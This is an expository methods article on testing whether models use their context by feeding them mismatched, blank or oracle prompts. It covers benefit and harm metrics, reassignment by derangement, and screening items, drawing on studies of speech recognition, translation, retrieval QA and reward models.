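# Mismatched and adversarial prompts as a test of whether a model uses its context

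## How the test works and what each result would mean

Many machine-learning models take a second input that is meant to guide their output. A speech recogniser gets a recording along with a line of text about the topic or a list of names that may come up. A translation system may get a sentence and a photograph of what it describes. A question-answering model gets retrieved documents, a robot gets an instruction with its camera view, and a safety classifier gets the policy it should apply. A model can accept such a prompt and still produce exactly what it would have produced without it, although developers tend to assume that the prompt guides the output.

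A simple way to test whether a model uses its context is to supply the wrong context on purpose and see whether the output gets worse. *ProfASR-Bench* (Piskala, 2025) reports this test on Whisper-small, an open speech recogniser from OpenAI, using synthetic recordings of professional talk. For a medical recording, the wrong prompt gave the topic as automotive repair. A recogniser that relied on its prompt should have done worse, perhaps writing an engine part where the speaker named a drug. Whisper-small's error rate barely changed with either wrong or helpful prompts. The wrong-prompt result alone cannot show whether Whisper-small is robust to bad prompts or does not use prompts at all.

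The recording in this example is the main input, written x: the thing the model works on. The prompt is the context, written c: the extra input meant to guide the output. With y for the output, the model is

p(y | x, c)

which is the probability of producing y given that recording and that prompt. Nothing in the formula forces c to matter. As Piskala points out, a recogniser builds its transcript piece by piece and can draw on c or ignore it at each step. If a model never draws on it, then p(y | x, c) = p(y | x, c′) for any two contexts c and c′, the empty one included. The test holds x fixed, changes c, and looks for a change in y.

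### Where the test came from

Researchers had been adding images to machine translation systems, on the theory that a picture helps with an ambiguous caption, but their results disagreed. Elliott (2018) brought the test to this field in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, giving systems the right sentence with a randomly chosen wrong image and measuring how much worse they translated. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, did something similar with the instructions given to language models. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some instructions instead asked whether the text was sports news, or made a remark about boiling bonito flakes, and the models often learned the task as fast as they did with relevant instructions. Later papers call the wrong context incongruent, adversarial,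 conflicting or misleading, among other names. "Mismatched context" covers all of these and does not imply an attack optimised against the model.

### Four conditions and three differences

A full test runs every item, with the same recording or question each time, under four conditions:

- matched: the context that belongs to the item
- none: no context, or a blank one
- mismatched: a context that is wrong on purpose
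- oracle: a context that contains the answer

The oracle condition has no counterpart in ordinary use. Piskala's version put the correct transcript in the prompt. This condition shows how far the context can change the output at all, so it is a candidate for a positive control, meaning a condition that must change the output if the context reaches the model and the test is working. If even the correct transcript changes nothing, a null result elsewhere (no detected difference between conditions) is very weak evidence about how the model treats wrong context.

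Let S be the model's score in a condition, on a scale where higher is better. Three differences matter:

Benefit: B = S(matched) − S(none)

Harm: H = S(none) − S(mismatched)

Content effect: C = S(matched) − S(mismatched) = B + H

The last equality holds because S(none) cancels in the sum. Elliott's measure, "image awareness", is C averaged over the test items. If S is an error rate, where lower is better, the two terms in each difference swap places, as Elliott notes.

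Speech researchers mostly use the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. *Think Before You Transcribe* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE-Bench, a benchmark that pairs each of 9,136 English and Chinese recordings with three lists of names: one correct, one empty and one entirely wrong. One model, Kimi-Audio, had an error rate of 5.4 percent with the correct list, 7.2 percent with the empty list and 13.7 percent with the wrong list. Its benefit is therefore 1.8 points (7.2 − 5.4), its harm is 6.5 points (13.7 − 7.2), and its content effect is 8.3 points (13.7 − 5.4).

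These differences measure how far the score moved but not what the outputs changed to. Another measure, the following rate, is the share of items on which the output is what the wrong context would imply. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) paired multiple-choice questions with passages that point to one particular wrong answer. On questions that six open-weight models had answered correctly with no passage, a true passage about the wrong year, place or entity drew the models to that wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and a false passage did so 75.4% of the time. Because the models are already right on these questions, the right passage cannot improve their score, so B cannot rise above zero and the test measures only harm.

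### Six patterns of results

The scores in this table are invented, with gaps of ten points throughout so that the patterns are easy to compare.

| Matched | None | Mismatched | B | H | C | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | The model follows the context, right or wrong |
| 80 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Selective use: it gains from right context and loses nothing to wrong context |
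| 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No use detected |
| 80 | 70 | 80 | 10 | −10 | 0 | Only the presence or form of a context helps |
| 60 | 70 | 60 | −10 | 10 | 0 | Any context disturbs the model |
| 70 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 | The model reads the context, which adds nothing the main input lacks, or distracts |

Real results are messier. The next table gives measured word error rates. Lower is better, so the signs of B, H and C have been reversed. The first three rows come from RACE-Bench. The other four come from *IndicContextEval* (Joshi, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which ran a similar comparison on natural speech in eight Indian languages. The baseline prompt named only the language. The matched list held terms from the recording's field, and the mismatched list held terms from an unrelated one.

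| Model | Matched | None | Mismatched | B | H | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-Instruct | 2.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 5.4 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 22.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 26.04 | 28.61 | 28.47 | 2.57 | −0.14 | 2.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.46 | 18.90 | 19.67 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 2.21 |
| Sarvam Audio | 15.70 | 16.86 | 16.69 | 1.16 | −0.17 | 0.99 |
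| Gemma-3N | 43.11 | 38.73 | 47.95 | −4.38 | 9.22 | 4.84 |

Kimi-Audio and Gemini 3 Flash follow the list whether it is right or wrong, though a wrong list hurts Kimi-Audio far more than a right one helps it. Training can make a model more prone to this. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 language models on questions accompanied by eight documents, and varied how many of the eight came from the question's own field. Training with more relevant documents improved answers when the test documents supported the right answer, but it worsened answers given without documents and made the models more vulnerable to documents that backed a wrong answer. The benefit therefore grew both because the models answered better with supporting documents and because they answered worse with none. A large B is not always a good sign, which is a reason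 to publish the three scores as well as the differences.

Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Transcribe show selective use. Both gain from the right list, and neither loses anything measurable to the wrong one.

Whisper-small belongs with "no use detected". The wording is cautious because individual outputs can change even when the average score does not. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average accuracy of Grok 4.20 without reasoning changed by 0.1 points. Accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 21.4 points, after a correction for sampling noise, but gains on other questions cancelled the losses.

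Context can help a translation system just by being present, whatever its content. *Does Multi-Encoder Help?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied systems that read the previous sentence as context. For Chinese to English, a system without context scored 18.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. With the real previous sentence as context, the score was 19.4. With random words, or with one fixed sentence used for every item, it was 19.5. Li and colleagues concluded that the context had acted as noise that kept the system from overfitting in training. But they trained a separate system on each kind of context, so the scores are better evidence of how context affects training than of how a trained model handles the wrong context.

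Gemma-3N comes closest to a model that any context makes worse, since even the right list raised its error rate by 4.38 points. It fits that description only loosely, because the wrong list raised the error rate twice as much.

With the correct list, the share of spoken names that Qwen2-Audio missed fell from 59.5% to 21.3%. This large gain barely changes the overall word error rate, so by that score the model appears to read the list without benefiting from it. A pattern of results applies to a particular combination of model, set of items and score.

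### Why robustness requires a benefit

If a model never uses its context, the distribution of its outputs is the same whatever c is, so its three scores are equal apart from sampling noise, and H is zero. H is also zero for a model that reads every context but uses only the good ones. Finding no harm therefore can't distinguish the two models, but B can, because it is zero for the first and positive for the second. The method's central rule is that absence of harm is evidence of robustness only where there is also a benefit.

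The RACE-Bench paper applies this reasoning to CAST, a version of Qwen3-Omni trained to write a short caption of the recording before transcribing it. CAST's error rate is 6.2% with no names and 6.3% with wrong names. Wang and colleagues argue that this stability "does not come from ignoring contextual information altogether". The result with the correct list supports their claim, because the error rate falls to 1.9%.

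The rule also detects when harm falls only because the model has been made to rely less on all context. In the MisleadQA experiments, Wang and colleagues instructed models to use only passages that apply to the question and otherwise to abstain. This roughly halved how often true but inapplicable passages misled the models, mainly because the models abstained far more. Accuracy fell even when the correct passage was present, but the following rate alone would have shown only an improvement.

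The test is harder to interpret when a model's score is already near zero, because the score can't fall much further. GPT-4.1 answered 3.8% of the questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, so no context could have lowered its score by more than 3.8 points. Zhang and colleagues warn against mistaking small changes in such cases for robustness.

The other is that a benefit with no harm can still conceal some harm. Let f be the effect of having any context at all, g the further gain from right content, and d the loss from wrong content. Then

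S(matched) = S(none) + f + g

S(mismatched) = S(none) + f − d

and so B = f + g, H = d − f, and C = g + d. If f, g and d are all 5 points, then B is 10 and H is 0. That looks exactly like selective use, although the wrong content costs the model 5 points. An increase from the mere presence of a prompt has covered the loss. Separating f from the rest takes a further condition, with a context of the same form and neutral content.

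### Why two conditions are too few

Many published tests use only two of the conditions. This takes fewer runs, but the invented table shows that it can give different behaviors the same score. A researcher who compares none with mismatched measures only H, which is ten points whether the model follows its context, is disturbed by any context, or is distracted by a wrong one. H is zero for both selective use and no use. A researcher who compares matched with mismatched measures only C, which is ten points for both selective use and distraction. C is zero when the model makes no use of the context, when any context helps, and when any context disturbs.

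Qwen3-Omni and Qwen2-Audio have the same measured content effect, 3.9 points of word error rate, but all of it is benefit for Qwen3-Omni and nearly all of it is harm for Qwen2-Audio. Judging by these figures, a developer could give Qwen3-Omni a list of uncertain quality but should hesitate to give one to Qwen2-Audio. A test without the empty list would not reveal this difference.

Research on translation with images added a third condition, with no image, for this reason. *Beyond Triplet* (2022) includes it because the effects of wrong images alone "might be opaque". Li, Ataman and Sennrich (2021), in *Vision Matters When It Should*, also reported a text-only score. Their image-reading model chose pronouns of the correct gender 80.9% of the time with the right image and 64.4% with a wrong one. A separately trained text-only model scored 73.9%, so the 16.5-point gap consists of a 7.0-point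 benefit from the right image and a 9.5-point harm from the wrong one.

Comparing a model's performance with the wrong list only to its baseline can mislead researchers about whether the model uses its context. Joshi and colleagues also tested the right list, but their rule for the wrong-list condition was that a drop in performance from the baseline shows the lists influence the model, and no drop shows the model ignores them. GPT-4o Transcribe had no drop, so by this rule it ignores the lists, but the right list cut its error rate by 2.57 points. In their discussion, Joshi and colleagues set the rule aside and describe the model as exploiting useful prompts selectively, which is the better reading.

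### Why predictions come before the run

The same study's results leave room for interpretation. Joshi and colleagues call Sarvam Audio context-blind. Its harm is almost identical to GPT-4o Transcribe's, −0.17 against −0.14, and its benefit of 1.16 points is about 7% of its baseline error rate, compared with 9% for GPT-4o Transcribe and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash, whose improvement they call strong. A benefit of 1.16 points may be too small to matter, but they stated no threshold in advance. Without one, it is hard to say why the same absence of harm counts as robustness in one model and context-blindness in another.

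Almost any result of a mismatched-context test can be interpreted in the model's favor, because a drop in score can be taken as evidence that the model uses its context and a stable score as evidence that it is robust. Writing down a prediction before the test prevents researchers from choosing between these interpretations afterward. The prediction should give the expected signs of B and H under each hypothesis, the smallest difference that would count, and the result required in the oracle condition before the other results are interpreted.

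Webson and Pavlick took one step of this kind. Apart from a side study of punctuation, they wrote every prompt they report before evaluating any of them, so they could not adjust the misleading instructions until a striking result appeared. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, went further in a test of benefit, with no mismatched condition, on oral-history cassettes from the 1970s and 80s. Before scoring the main data they registered four predictions and froze the analysis code. They expected that the full prompt, with names, biography and vocabulary, would do four things:

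- lower the word error rate
- improve the recognition of names
- beat a generic prompt
- add listed words that nobody had said

The data supported none of the four. For GPT-4o Transcribe, word error rate rose by a median of 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a 1.1-point fall to a 1.0-point rise. The interval is narrow, but the plan did not specify a smallest effect of interest. Cochran and colleagues acknowledge that treating the interval as a bound on any practical effect is therefore a judgement made after the fact.

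### Three claims that need different evidence

People discussing these tests often confuse three claims: that the model does not need the context, that it does not use the context, and that it resists wrong context.

Comparing S(none) with S(matched) shows whether a model can do without the context. A model may do well without a context and still change its output when one is present. *Towards Multimodal Simultaneous Neural Machine Translation* (2020) illustrates this with systems that use an image and start translating before the sentence is over. Wrong images hurt badly when a system had received only a few words, but made hardly any difference once it had the whole sentence, since the words were then enough. A researcher who had tested only whole sentences might have concluded that the design makes no use of images.

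The claim that a model does not use its context at all is the strongest of the three and the hardest to support, because it requires p(y | x, c) to be the same for every context. Equal average scores do not establish it, because gains and losses can cancel, as they did in the pseudo-word experiment. A statistical test that finds no significant difference does not establish it either. Webson and Pavlick concede in a footnote that such a result does not entail "no difference", and they rest their argument on how small the gaps are. A null result supports only the narrower claim that no use of context was detected on these items, with this score and these wrong contexts.

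The test shows that a model resists wrong context only if wrong context does almost no harm and correct context helps, and only for the kind of wrong context tested. In the MisleadQA experiments, models followed a true passage about the wrong year, place or entity less than a third of the time, but followed a false passage about the right one three times out of four.

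## Making the wrong context

There are many ways to make a context wrong, and each changes some things while keeping others the same. Suppose a speech recogniser has to transcribe a cardiologist who tells a patient to take warfarin, a blood thinner. The matched prompt is "Topic: cardiology. Drug: warfarin." A researcher could replace it in seven ways:

| Change | New prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
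| Delete it | (no prompt) | Whether having a context helps |
| Blank it | "Topic: none. Drug: none." | Whether the information helps, with the form of the prompt kept |
| Use random words | "Gravel: lantern. Often: seventeen." | Whether meaningful text matters, at the same length |
| Use another item's context | "Topic: dermatology. Drug: tretinoin." | Whether the context has to belong to the item |
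| Use another domain's context | "Topic: car repair. Part: gasket." | Whether the general topic matters |
| Change one decisive fact | "Topic: cardiology. Drug: heparin." | Whether the model uses that fact |
| Reverse its meaning | "Topic: cardiology. Drug: anything but warfarin." | Whether the model uses the meaning of the prompt or only its words |

Deleting or blanking the prompt removes information without adding anything false, so it gives the no-context score but can't show what false information would do. Researchers also check test items by removing the image and asking a model to guess the answer. Random words can also be used to test whether the form of an instruction helps by itself.

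Changing one fact in the context gives the most specific prediction. If the prompt contains "heparin" and the recogniser writes it where the speaker said "warfarin", the word almost certainly came from the prompt, and the researcher can count how often this happens. Removing a single clause from a safety classifier's policy is a similar test.

Reversing a prompt's meaning is a useful test only where the meaning should affect the output. "Anything but warfarin" may help a recogniser as much as the original prompt, and this would not be a fault, because the reversed prompt still contains the word the recogniser needs. A classifier that gave the same verdicts under "allow" and "forbid" would be useless.

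Several changes to the context can also form a graded series. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) tests models on a game about abstract figures called tangrams, with earlier rounds as context. The eight conditions include the real rounds in order, the same rounds reordered, the real rounds without those about the target figure, rounds from one other game, rounds mixed from many games, and no rounds. Comparing neighbouring conditions shows the effect of one factor at a time, such as the order of the rounds or what they reveal about the target figure.

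### Why plausible errors test more

A model can ignore an absurd context and still follow a plausible one. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this by changing one fact in a document and asking six language models a question about it. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, and altered names in steps from slight to comical. One document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, as 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when they changed the document's figure to 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when they changed it to 300 mg.

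Across the 1,294 questions, too, the models adopted the document's answer less often the further it was from their own. A test that used only tenfold errors would therefore have made all six models look more robust than they were. Over the full range of errors, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 61% of the cases where its own answer had been right, and Claude Opus did so in 31%.

Irrelevant passages also do more damage when they are close to the question. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave language models a question with a passage that did not answer it, and told them to abstain if the passage held no answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as

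DE = 1 − p(abstain | question, passage)

which is the probability that the model answers anyway. The irrelevant passages that a search system ranked highest had the largest effect on average. Adding a second ranking stage, which normally improves search, increased the effect among the top results. In systems that retrieve documents, the wrong contexts a model meets in practice are mostly of this close kind.

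If no close passage exists, a researcher can write one. Amiraz and colleagues had a language model generate four types of passages: those that cover a related topic, answer the question for a hypothetical situation, deny a wrong answer, or offer a wrong answer as a possibility. For the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, a related-topic passage gave his son's birth date.

By this standard, the car-repair prompt that Piskala gave Whisper-small for a medical recording was easy to ignore. A prompt from another branch of medicine would have been a harder test. But even absurd contexts can do harm. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), random passages lowered a prompted model's performance by more than 10 points on average. Such a drop does not necessarily mean that the model adopted information from the passages, because random text can disrupt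 a model's answers even when the model doesn't use what the text says.

### How to reassign contexts

Giving each item another item's context is often the best default. This makes the pairings wrong without changing the set of contexts, so every context is still genuine and their average length and style stay the same.

Existing contexts can be rearranged among the items to make mismatched prompts. The first requirement is that no item keeps its own context, which makes the rearrangement a derangement. An ordinary random shuffle usually fails this requirement. On average it leaves one item with its own context, however many items there are, and the chance that it leaves none is only about 37%. A shift by one place always works: item 1 gets the context of item 2, item 2 gets that of item 3, and the last item gets that of the first. Shuffling the list before the shift is best, because neighbouring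 items in a dataset often come from the same conversation or recording session.

The second step is to check that the new context isn't correct by chance. Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, trained a model to complete programs that draw mechanical parts, using a short header that names features of the part, such as "circle thin". The headers use only a few features, so many parts share a header. When Xiao gave each of 10,000 training programs another program's header, between 8.8% and 9.7% of the headers were still correct.

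Accidental matches make a model look less sensitive to its context than it is. If a fraction a of the mismatched contexts is in fact right, and those items are typical of the rest, the measured content effect is

C(measured) = (1 − a) × C

If 9% of randomly reassigned contexts happen to be right, a true effect of 10 points is measured as 9.1. With a context that takes only two equally common values, such as "formal" or "informal", a random reassignment would be right half the time, and the measured effect would be half the true one. Amiraz and colleagues filtered retrieved passages with a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another, removing every passage that contained or implied the correct answer.

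The third step is to match length, format and language. An English word list for a Hindi recording is wrong in both language and topic, so nobody could tell which mistake caused a drop in performance. Length also matters. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) studied worked examples that made prompts five to eight times longer. Ovcharov measured how far the examples moved a model's internal state, then replaced them with random text of the same length. The random text produced 79% as large a shift as the real examples in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 14% in Granite 8B. Ovcharov acknowledges that length may not account for all of this effect, since random text also has unusual words and no syntax. Without the control, however, a reader would have attributed the whole shift to the content of the examples.

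Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, offer a useful set of conditions for reward models, which are models that score answers. They scored each response under its own prompt and under several substitutes:

- a fixed generic instruction, such as "Please respond."
- four random prompts from other items
- the four most similar prompts, excluding any from the same conversation
- four random prompts within 10% of the original's length in words
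- three prompts for a related task
- three paraphrases of the original

Paraphrases are the condition researchers are most likely to forget. They keep the meaning and change the wording, so they show how much scores change because of wording alone. A mismatched prompt should change scores clearly more than paraphrases do before anyone attributes the effect to its content.

Several reassignments are better than one, because a single pairing can be lucky. Shifts by one, two and three places give every item a different wrong context each time. With K reassignments, a researcher can also ask how unusual the real pairing is. If k of them score at least as well as the real pairing, the p-value is

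p = (1 + k) / (K + 1)

In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) used 79 reassignments in this way, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/80.

Their study also shows a weakness of shuffling. They trained small models, called probes, to predict whether an image classifier was right, using the classifier's output and signals from inside it. They then created artificial labels for which the internal signals carried no extra information. A comparison between real and shuffled signals should have found no gain, yet it found one in 308 of 1,920 evaluations. A full shuffle also breaks the natural relation between the two inputs, much as pairing heart consultations with engine parts creates combinations that never occur in use. Reassigning signals only between cases with similar outputs preserves more of that relation, but it reduced the false gains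 only to 293. Changing the rule for when to stop training the probes removed most of the false gains in both comparisons. A mismatched-context test on a finished model involves no retraining, so it avoids the stopping rule problem. Reassigning within similar groups still makes the wrong pairs more realistic, but it also makes accidental matches more likely, so checking for them matters more.

The last step before the run is to fix the predictions, the wording of each context, the random seed for the reassignment, and the rule for excluding accidental matches. Xiao fixed the list of test programs, the decision rules and the analysis scripts before generating the main results, and gave every model in a comparison the same wrong header for a given program.

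### Swapping two names in search results

One way to make a wrong context is to swap two names in it. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to rank products or services, such as the best SUVs, using short excerpts from web pages. They then picked two of the ranked names at random, exchanged them everywhere in the excerpts, and asked for a new ranking. The swap made the facts about those two names wrong but kept the length, style and vocabulary of the excerpts the same.

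They measured the average number of places each name moved. In a second condition, they left the text unchanged and shuffled the order of the excerpts.

| Type of name | Two names swapped | Excerpts reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 2.60 | 2.30 |
| Niche | 4.63 | 4.15 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on its training for well-known names, and that the content of the excerpts directly drives its rankings of niche ones. The swap results are weak evidence for this. Reordering the excerpts introduces no false information, yet it moved the rankings almost as much as the swap did. The swap moved well-known names only 0.30 places more than reordering did, and niche names only 0.48 places more.

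The swap itself could explain only a little of the movement. If GPT-4o had followed the altered excerpts perfectly, the two names would have traded places and the others would have stayed where they were. Two random names in a list of ten are 3.67 places apart on average, so the average movement over the whole list would have been 2 × 3.67 / 10, or about 0.73 places. The rest of the movement must have another cause. Counting how often the two swapped names traded places would have been more informative.

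When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only the excerpts, reordering moved niche names less, by just 0.46 places. A perfect response to the swap could have stood out against that, but they report the swap only without this instruction.

### Reward models without the question

A reward model's main input is the answer it scores, and its context is the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much such models depend on the question. They generated 32 step-by-step solutions to each problem in several mathematics benchmarks and scored each solution with its real question. They then scored it again after deleting the question, swapping in the question from another problem, or replacing the numbers in the question with random ones. They measured the absolute difference between the two scores.

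Deleting the question barely changed the reward models' scores. Swapping questions changed them more, and altering the numbers changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Xu and colleagues also cut parts of the solution, and keeping only the final answer changed the scores far more than deleting the question did. They concluded that the question matters little and that reward models mainly judge whether the reasoning is internally consistent.

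They then tested a reward model in its practical use, choosing the best of N solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model chose among them. The next table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct, averaged over four benchmarks. With no reward model, the average was 64.4%.

| Question shown to the reward model | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
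|---|---|---|---|
| The real question | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| None | 65.3 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Another problem's question | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.4 |

Deleting the question lowered a score of 66 by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The reward model adds only about two points, so even a complete loss of useful ranking could lower the score by little more than that. At N = 4, the deletion removed half of the reward model's contribution. The drops are also small enough for noise to matter, and Xu and colleagues give no intervals.

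The second set of results could show a larger difference, because the solutions came from a much weaker Llama model with one billion parameters, which scored 24.8 without a reward model. One reward model was trained to evaluate whole solutions and the other to evaluate individual steps.

| Reward model | N | Real question | None | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions | 4 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
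| Whole solutions | 8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Individual steps | 4 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 23.1 |
| Individual steps | 8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

With the real question, the reward models added between 4.7 and 10.4 points. Deleting the question lowered this gain by 0.4 to 3.0 points, so most of it remained. Swapping the question removed at least nine tenths of the gain and, in three of the four cases, left the score below 24.8. In the terms of the previous section, the benefit B is small and the harm H is large, at 4.4 to 8.2 points.

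These models clearly use the question when it is present, since swapping it changed the results so much. They can probably work without it because a worked solution repeats much of it, including the numbers and the quantity to find. This would also explain why altering the numbers had such a large effect, since the question then contradicts the solution line by line. Lowering the score in that case is correct, because the solution no longer answers the question. Xu and colleagues do recognise that consistency between question and solution matters. Their evidence supports the claim that a reward model can often do without the question, but not the claim that the question has little influence.

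Choosing the best of N also misses any effect of a prompt that raises the scores of all its responses by the same amount, because their order doesn't change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead compared scores across prompts, using responses that people had rated for helpfulness. With the real prompts, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model. When one generic instruction replaced every prompt, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the scores were little help in identifying which prompts had received good responses.

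Reward models may respond to parts of a prompt that should make no difference. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test that changed only a demographic attribute in the prompt and kept the response identical. The reward model scored the response systematically higher when the attribute was white or male.

### When a drop comes from unfamiliar input

The reward-model study shows how a small drop in performance can lead researchers to underestimate a model's use of context. Researchers can also make the opposite error, concluding from a large drop under noise or a blank that the model relied on the information they removed. If every training example had a sensible context, an empty slot or a string of random words is unfamiliar input, and the model may perform badly for that reason, regardless of how much the original context contributed. Modrzejewski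 and Radzikowski give this warning about their own generic prompts.

Xiao's drawing programs show how badly this can distort a result. Xiao gave each model the first 40% of a program and measured what share of the intended features appeared in the finished part.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct header | 0.523 |
| Wrong header | 0.325 |
| Header removed | 0.243 |
| Separate model, trained without headers | 0.406 |

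If the no-context score comes from removing the header, the harm from a wrong header is 0.243 − 0.325, or −0.08, so the wrong header seems to help. If it comes from a separate model that never had headers, the harm is 0.406 − 0.325, or +0.08, and the benefit of a correct header shrinks from 0.28 to 0.12. Removing the header put the trained model in a situation it had never seen. Its programs ran more often than the separate model's, but 59% of those that ran produced none of the intended features.

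Comparison with the separate model better shows what a developer gains or loses by adding headers. But because the models differ, the comparison mixes the effect of the header with the effects of training on headers.

A wrong header might also lower the score because it is unfamiliar, since the trained model had only seen headers that fitted their programs. To test this, Xiao trained a control model on the same programs and headers, but paired each program with another program's header. Mismatched headers were normal for this model, and it had no reliable link between header and program to learn. Over three training runs, switching from correct to wrong headers lowered the original model's score by 0.124, 0.241 and 0.230. The control's score changed by no more than 0.016 in any run. A general reaction to odd input therefore cannot explain the original model's drop, which depended on what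 it had learned about the meaning of headers. The control was weaker overall, scoring about 0.06 below the model trained without headers, but its scores were high enough to fall as far as the original model's did.

Training a control takes too many resources for many tests, and is impossible when a company offers a model only as a service. An easier precaution is to use genuine contexts from other items alongside any blank or noise condition. If the score drops under noise but not under a genuine wrong context, unfamiliar input is a likely cause. If the score also drops under the genuine wrong context, but doesn't change when the right context is paraphrased, the context's content is the better explanation.

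## Choosing items that cannot be answered without the context

A good speech recogniser can correctly transcribe a clear recording of the word "warfarin" whatever drug the prompt lists. Because the prompt is redundant here, a model that weighs both inputs sensibly loses no accuracy when the prompt is wrong, and its score looks the same as that of a model that ignores prompts.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Visual Awareness in Multimodal Neural Machine Translation*, express the information that an image adds to a translation task as

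U(y | x) − U(y | x, c)

Here U(y | x) is the uncertainty about the translation given the sentence alone, and U(y | x, c) is the uncertainty given both the sentence and the image. If the sentence leaves no uncertainty, the difference between the two is zero, and even a perfect model gains no information about the translation from the image.

A wrong context can still lower accuracy on items that a model can answer without it. The misleading passages in MisleadQA made models change answers they had already got right. A drop on these redundant items therefore shows that the model trusts its context too much, although the absence of a drop means little.

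Most test sets mix items that need the context with items that don't. If a fraction q of the items need it, and wrong context has no effect on the rest, then

C(measured) = q × C(items that need the context)

The fraction of items that need the context, q, can be tiny. Multi30K, for years the standard data for translation with images, contains about 31,000 English image captions with translations. In *Tackling Ambiguity with Images*, Futeral, Schmid and colleagues (2022) searched its English–French test sets for captions with an ambiguous word that only the picture could resolve. They found 21 and 20 in two sets of 1,000, and 6 in a set of 461. With q at 2%, a 50-point drop on the captions that need the image would lower the overall score by one point.

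### How to screen items

Screening starts with a run of every item without its context, with the prompt and settings otherwise unchanged. On multiple-choice questions some of the right answers will be luck. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among m options on the others, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/m, so

k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets about 25% of them right. If it can answer a third of the questions and guesses on the rest, it gets about 50%.

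Luck also affects which items are chosen. If a model guesses on 1,000 four-option questions that nobody could answer without the image, it gets about 250 right. A researcher who discards those keeps 750 questions that the model got wrong, so its no-image score on them is zero. If the model then guesses afresh when it sees wrong images, it scores 25%, and the harm comes out as 0 − 25 = −25 points, as though wrong images had helped. To prevent this, the researcher can run each item several times and discard only those that the model answers correctly well above the chance rate. The no-context score for the final comparison should also come from a fresh run, not the run used to select the items.

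Items that a model can answer without the context are still worth keeping as a separate group, because they test whether a wrong context can overturn an answer the model already has. Items that need the context test whether the model uses it, and averaging the two groups together hides this difference.

Items whose right answer changes with the context are even better. Each item pairs one question with two contexts that lead to different right answers. A model that ignores its context gives the same answer both times and is right once, so its expected score is 50%. Each context is matched to its own answer and mismatched to the other.

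*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a thoroughly screened Polish benchmark of 2,366 questions about 1,117 images. Nearly 30% of the images came from annotators' private collections, so they were absent from web training data. The team gave models the questions without the images, and rewrote or removed the questions that models could answer. They also gave models the image and the answer options without the question. If models chose the right answer more than about 60% of the time, the wrong options were too weak, so the annotators replaced them, added more, or made the question open-ended.

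In the final scoring, Kołos and colleagues rotated the options of each multiple-choice question and counted an answer only if the model chose correctly in every rotation. A model that always picks the second option gets no credit under this rule, but one that picks an option for its wording and sticks to it will still be right one time in m, where m is the number of options. Yes/no questions, which make up over a third of the total, can also still be guessed correctly half the time.

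### What translation researchers learned from captions

The need to screen items became clear over several years of work on translation with images. In 2018 Elliott gave wrong images to three publicly available systems, and only one was sensitive to the change. Elliott recommended the comparison as a sanity check for future systems. Many researchers read such results as a sign that the systems could not extract or combine visual information well enough.

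In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) suspected that a translator rarely needs the picture in Multi30K because the captions are short and simple. To test this, they hid words from the source sentences. When translating complete captions from English into French, their image-reading systems scored 70.7 to 70.9 on METEOR, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and a text-only system scored 70.6. When they hid colour words, about 3% of the text, the image-reading systems did significantly better than the text-only one. On the 247 test sentences with a hidden colour word, the best systems got 44.5% of colours right, compared with 32.5% for the text-only system.

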